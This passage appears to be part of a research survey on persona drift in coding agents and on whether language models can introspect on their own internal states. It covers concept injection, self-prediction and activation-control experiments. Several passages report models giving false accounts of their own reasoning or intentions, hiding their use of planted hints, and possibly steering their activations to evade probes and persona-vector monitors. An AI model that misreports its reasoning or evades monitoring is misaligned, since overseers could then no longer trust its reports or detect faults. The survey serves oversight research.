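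The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models. Ding and colleagues tested four Claude models at more points early in the session to find out when the gap appeared.

| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.12 |

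In three of the models, most of the change had happened by step 25. Opus 4.1 looks stable, but it had little room to fall because it averaged only 0.88 after filler text in the main comparison. Across all 57 sessions, the gap was present early and declined slightly. Context compression barely affected it, with an average change of −0.03 over 169 compressions.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. In tests of Claude Sonnet 5 across the 57 sessions, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165, while another found −0.116. Five judges combined gave 0.037, about 1% of the scale. The judges agreed more closely on which models changed most. In a September 2026 extension, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

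"Drift" may also be the wrong word for this effect. Excerpts from unrelated sessions changed the answers about as much as the real history did, so the models seem to react to coding transcripts in general. In the main comparison, they were reading a transcript that Claude had written rather than continuing their own work. An agent that names a favourite language hasn't necessarily become less careful.

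The evidence on practical effects is mixed. When told to output a single command with no introduction, the four Claude models complied 17.5 to 52.9 percentage points less often after a real session than after filler. But when three models had to continue work that used tools, their next tool call was more accurate after a real excerpt from the session than after an excerpt from an unrelated task. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the file names and error messages in the session excerpt.

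A short reminder brought back the usual assistant manner. With Claude Sonnet 5, it raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.91, while unrelated reminders with the same structure raised it to between 1.90 and 2.16. However, the reminder supplies part of the answer, because it states that the model has no aesthetic preferences and the judge gives high scores to answers that deny having them.

Ding and colleagues also pushed Qwen 3 32B back towards the assistant end of the axis. Its activations moved as intended, but the judge's score fell by 0.24. They changed only one layer, whereas Lu and colleagues had to cap several to get a useful effect, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Still, a model's replies can be abnormal even when its reading on the axis is normal.

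*Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a drift detector that needs only text and adds a warning to a working agent's input. In a test with 20 prompts and six models, the warnings made the models slightly better at rejecting false claims about earlier agreements. For destructive commands, the average score fell slightly, possibly by chance, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 0.145. The paper suggests that quoting an earlier command to delete a directory made the deletion seem more familiar to some models. In *Feedback That Backfires*, quoting a failed call likewise made models more likely to repeat it. A drift warning should therefore probably describe what the agent ought to do rather than quote the bad example.

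## Whether models have special access to their own states

When an agent gives its fix an 85% chance of being correct, that estimate may draw on activations that readers of the run can't see, or only on text they can. Philosophers use the term privileged access for a way of knowing one's own mental states that outsiders lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hunger, which people notice without watching their own behaviour but others have to infer. Under the paper's strict definition, a language model has privileged access to a fact if it can get at the fact through its internal states, but an observer with only its input and output texts can't reliably work it out.

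Whether models have special access to their own states affects what should monitor an agent. A harness can give another model the full record of the run, so the agent's own estimate adds something only if it contains information the other model couldn't get from that record.

### Why an accurate report is not enough

A model can describe itself correctly without examining itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because it learned to say so in training. A model's confidence estimate may likewise reflect only how hard the question looks, which another model could judge just as well.

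Earlier research had found that a model could write a sentence and then correctly report its own *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compared such reports with guesses by other models that saw the same prompt and sentence. As Aoki and colleagues summarise the results, a model generally reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence, whatever the real setting, and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence. The other models could infer the temperature equally well, so the reports were not evidence of privileged access.

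A fair comparison must also limit the outsider's methods, because anyone with a copy of the model could run it and see what it does. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites a proposal to count a self-report as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

### Models that predict their own answers

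In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than a second model can when both are trained on the same evidence about that behaviour.

1. They recorded a model's answers to prompts such as "complete this list of animals".
2. They trained the model on 30,000 examples to predict properties of its answers, such as the second character. It had to reply at once, without writing out any reasoning.
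3. They trained a different model on the same number of examples about the first model's answers.
4. Both models then predicted the first model's answers on six datasets left out of the training.

| Model whose answers were predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

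Each model predicted itself better than the other model could, so the advantage can't be explained by one being more capable. Extra training examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. But the ability depended on training, since GPT-4o had predicted itself correctly only 32.6% of the time beforehand. GPT-3.5's advantage was also just 0.8 percentage points.

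Binder and colleagues then changed the trained GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new training questions about itself. Afterwards, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, which suggests that it hadn't simply memorised facts about its old answers.

They suspect that the model works out its answer internally and then identifies the property from that answer. That would explain why the models failed on longer outputs. The models did no better than guessing the most common result when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. A coding agent's run is far longer than a film review, so these results give little reason to expect an agent to forecast its run well before starting.

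The trained models also predicted how likely they were to give each answer, although their training had included only the most likely one. This resembles stated confidence, but a model can predict which answer it will give without being able to assess whether that answer is right.

In the most relevant test of self-described traits, Binder and colleagues found that a model had no advantage in predicting its own behaviour. Models had to predict whether Llama would show a form of sycophancy by changing its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, reached 76.5%. Both were well above the 50% baseline, so Llama's predictions about this trait were informative, but they were no better than another model's.

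### Comparing a model with its near-twin

A model could have an advantage in judging its own states simply because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) therefore compared models with very similar ones. The 21 open models it tested had 1.5 to 405 billion parameters and included versions of the same model that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

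They chose a kind of knowledge that they could measure directly. For two sentences S₁ and S₂ that differ slightly, one grammatical and one not, a model's internal preference is

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the sentence. They also asked each model which sentence was better and computed a similar score, ΔMeta, from the probabilities of its possible replies. If model A has privileged access, its ΔMeta should match its own ΔDirect more closely than it matches that of a near-twin B.

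On the 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed, the correlation between the two scores never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a version with a different random start. In a second experiment, the models chose which of two words better continued a text. Some of the texts were nonsense or random words, so there was no right answer to make all the models agree. Again, no model had an advantage in reporting on itself.

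The two papers can both be right because they tested different things. Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, while Song and colleagues used models without such training and asked about probabilities that a model may never need to report. Song and colleagues accept that larger or closed models might do better. Binder and colleagues did not include a nearly identical model as a control, so resemblance between the predicting model and the one it predicts could explain some of Llama's 17-point advantage over GPT-4o.

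The closest match to an agent is a second copy of the same model. If the copy receives exactly the same input, it computes essentially the same activations, so it has whatever access to these internal states the agent has. In practice, the input usually differs. Kaddour and colleagues, for example, gave the second copy only the task and the patch.

### Describing behaviour learned in training

Binder and colleagues asked about single answers, but a developer may also want to know about a model's general habits. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in particular ways and then asked them to describe themselves. One model, trained to make risky choices, described its attitude to lotteries as "risk-seeking". Another, trained to write insecure code, reported that its code was insecure.

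Lindsey argues that such answers require privileged access, but they don't meet Binder and colleagues' definition, because anyone who read the training examples could reach the same conclusion. Song and colleagues object that a model's pretraining text may already link insecure code with statements about writing it, so training on the code could make the statements more likely.

A later experiment by Plunkett and colleagues weakens that second objection. According to Lindsey, they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices using randomly generated weights for how much each attribute, such as a product feature, should count. The models then reported the weights accurately without seeing their own choices. Ordinary text wouldn't contain those weights, though someone with enough of the training choices could estimate them. Singh and colleagues add that the models may have stored this knowledge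 during training and may not be monitoring themselves as they choose.

Asking a model about itself could therefore help a developer find an unwanted habit that training has just created. The evidence gives much weaker support to the claim that a model can describe traits nobody deliberately trained, and the gap between persona and behaviour is a reason to doubt it. The evidence also does not show that an agent would notice a single careless act that departs from its usual behaviour, such as skipping a test.

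### Detecting concepts placed in activations

Lindsey changed a model's activations directly, so that the text held no clue. His technique, concept injection, works as follows.

1. A program asks the model to "Tell me about" a word, such as "dust", and records its activations just before it replies. Subtracting the average activations for other words leaves a vector that represents the concept.
2. In a new conversation, the prompt explains that a researcher may inject thoughts into the model, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about.
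3. In some trials the program adds the vector to the activations at one layer. In control trials it adds nothing.
4. A second model judges the reply. To count as a success, the reply must be coherent, report an injection before mentioning the concept and then identify the concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The standard Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 control trials, though the true rate could still be up to about 3%. Injecting the same vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result.

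A "yes" in this experiment was therefore strong evidence of an injection, but a "no" was only weak evidence against one. Suppose half of all trials contain an injection, and a model detects 20% of the injections with no false alarms. After a "no", the chance of an injection falls only from 50% to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or about 44%.

The low false-alarm rate also depended on the wording of the question. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% with one. Its replies suggested that it had recognised the concept in only two of the 50 injection trials. This setup is closer to that of an agent at work, because nobody tells the agent what kind of fault to expect.

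Other researchers have reproduced parts of this result in open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a replication with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and a study in which a little extra training raised detection to as much as 95.5%. The trained models identified 71.2% of concepts that were not in that training, with no false alarms, so poor self-detection may partly reflect a lack of training. The replications in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) support a more limited conclusion, that models can detect that something is wrong but can't identify the injected concept.

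Singh and colleagues tested whether models detect a change to their activations or just an unusual situation. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt it was obsessed with a concept, but left its activations unchanged. Lindsey's basic result had held for Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, but both models often reported an injection in these trials too. When the models could also choose "the prompt was manipulated", they still couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart. Gemma-3-27B failed in the same way.

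Lindsey tested different models and found some evidence that Claude can keep injected concepts separate from text. When he injected a concept while a model read an unrelated sentence, the model could often name the concept and still copy the sentence word for word. This shows that the injection didn't replace what the model had read, but it doesn't show that the model can identify where an unusual state came from. A general sense of irregularity could still be a useful alarm for an agent, as long as nobody trusts the agent's explanation of the cause.

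Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how such explanations can be wrong. He put a random word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually called the word an accident. When he injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before that reply, it more often claimed the word as intentional, sometimes with an invented reason. Injecting the concept afterwards had no such effect. The model's claim therefore depended on its earlier internal state and not just on the text, but it was still false.

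### Reporting and steering activations

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapted neurofeedback, a neuroscience method in which people see a measure of their brain activity and try to change it. A program chose a direction in a model's activations and labelled sentences 0 or 1, depending on where the model's activations for each sentence fell along that direction. The model saw many labelled sentences and had to label a new one. In another task, it had to shift its activations towards a given label.

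The models learned to label and control their activations to some extent. They did best with a direction that separated moral from immoral sentences, and worse with directions that had no clear meaning. Even then, their labels were much less accurate than the activations would have allowed. Control was much weaker when the program supplied the sentence than when the model could write its own.

A model can predict the labels without access to the activations they come from. If most sentences labelled 1 describe kind acts, a reader can label the next one by its content. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input words alone, before the model had processed them in context, and these matched or beat the model's own predictions for the directions without an obvious meaning. They also defined a direction using randomly shuffled moral labels, so that a sentence's meaning didn't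 help predict its label. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. These results show that models' earlier success didn't require access to their activations, but they don't prove that models lack it, because a random direction may also be harder to detect.

The same criticism applies to *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), which reports that models can monitor how strongly they hold competing beliefs, for instance when a prompt contradicts a fact they have learned. Singh and colleagues got similar or better accuracy from classifiers that saw only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome".

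Aoki and colleagues made the control task stricter by fixing the text. The model wrote the same sentence 50 times, and after each attempt it received a score calculated from its activations. It had to raise the score without knowing what the score measured. With neutral film-review sentences, the activations became more positive over time whether the scores rewarded positive activations, rewarded negative ones or were random. Without the random scores for comparison, this drift could easily have looked like control. Across four models and three datasets, the real effects were small and inconsistent.

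*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) found small but statistically significant control over activations in three of ten models when the sentence was fixed. A model that could steer its activations might prevent probes and persona vectors from detecting a problem. The paper concludes that such control may not yet threaten these monitors but needs tracking as models improve.

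### Tests based on choices

A model may have learned from human writing how to sound self-aware. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, ICLR 2026) therefore scores what models do instead of what they report. It tests 17 models using experiments adapted from those psychologists use on animals.

In the Delegate Game, a model and a simulated teammate each answer 50 questions, and the model learns how often the teammate is right. The model can then answer each new question or pass it to the teammate, aiming for as many correct answers as possible. A model that can sense its own uncertainty should pass the teammate the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman had identified these questions in a separate test, and used statistical controls to remove the influence of visible signs of difficulty.

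The models' decisions still correlated with their internal uncertainty, at most at about 0.3 to 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for 25% of the variation. Newer models tended to do better, but results differed between question sets. Models also relied heavily on how hard a question looked.

In the Second Chance Game, the model is told that its previous answer was wrong but doesn't see that answer, and has to give a different one. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have answered. Because a model may change its answer anyway, Ackerman compared the results with trials in which the model was told only that its response had been lost. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini succeeded on both question sets in a way that Ackerman could not explain by other strategies, such as choosing at random.

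The Delegate Game is the better evidence about confidence because it suggests that models can act on an internal signal as well as on the question's appearance. But Ackerman's slides include no comparison with a second model, which might predict the same mistakes from clues that the controls missed. Ackerman also can't rule out that models learned facts about their own abilities during training.

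### Why each kind of report needs its own test

A model can describe some of its processing correctly and some incorrectly, even within arithmetic. Ji-An and colleagues describe earlier research in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly reported the steps it had used to find the whole-number part of 5 × √0.64. When asked to add 36 and 59, it got the right answer through several parallel mechanisms, one of which recognised sums near 92, but then described steps it hadn't taken.

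Different kinds of self-report seem to depend on different mechanisms. Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts best about two-thirds of the way through its layers, while its judgement of whether it had meant to write a word was most sensitive to changes just past halfway. Ackerman found that the models that were good at judging their confidence were not always the ones that could predict their own answers. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, models often used hints that researchers had planted in prompts but usually did not mention them in their written reasoning.

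An agent that can detect an injected concept may still be unable to tell whether its patch works, and one with well-calibrated confidence may still describe its character wrongly. A good M-ratio doesn't show that a model has special access to its own states, because it measures how much information a confidence rating contains, not whether an outsider could have supplied it. The most direct evidence on confidence comes from an old study by Kadavath and colleagues. According to Binder and colleagues, it compared models' predictions of their own knowledge with predictions by other models, and got mixed but generally positive results with models of roughly GPT-3's ability.

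*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), which trained models to report simple internal signals, leaves the question of privileged access open and suggests training a different model to predict the same reports. A developer could adapt this test for a coding agent. After each run, the agent would estimate the chance that it had succeeded. A closely related model, trained on the agent's past runs and their outcomes, would read the record of the run and estimate the same chance. If the agent's AUROC on new runs was 0.75 and the other model's was 0.65, the agent would probably be using information that the other model couldn't get from the record. If both scored 0.75, the agent's estimate would be just as useful for choosing which patches to check, but it wouldn't be evidence of privileged access. The developer would need to repeat the comparison for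 any other report, such as whether the agent would ever skip a failing test.
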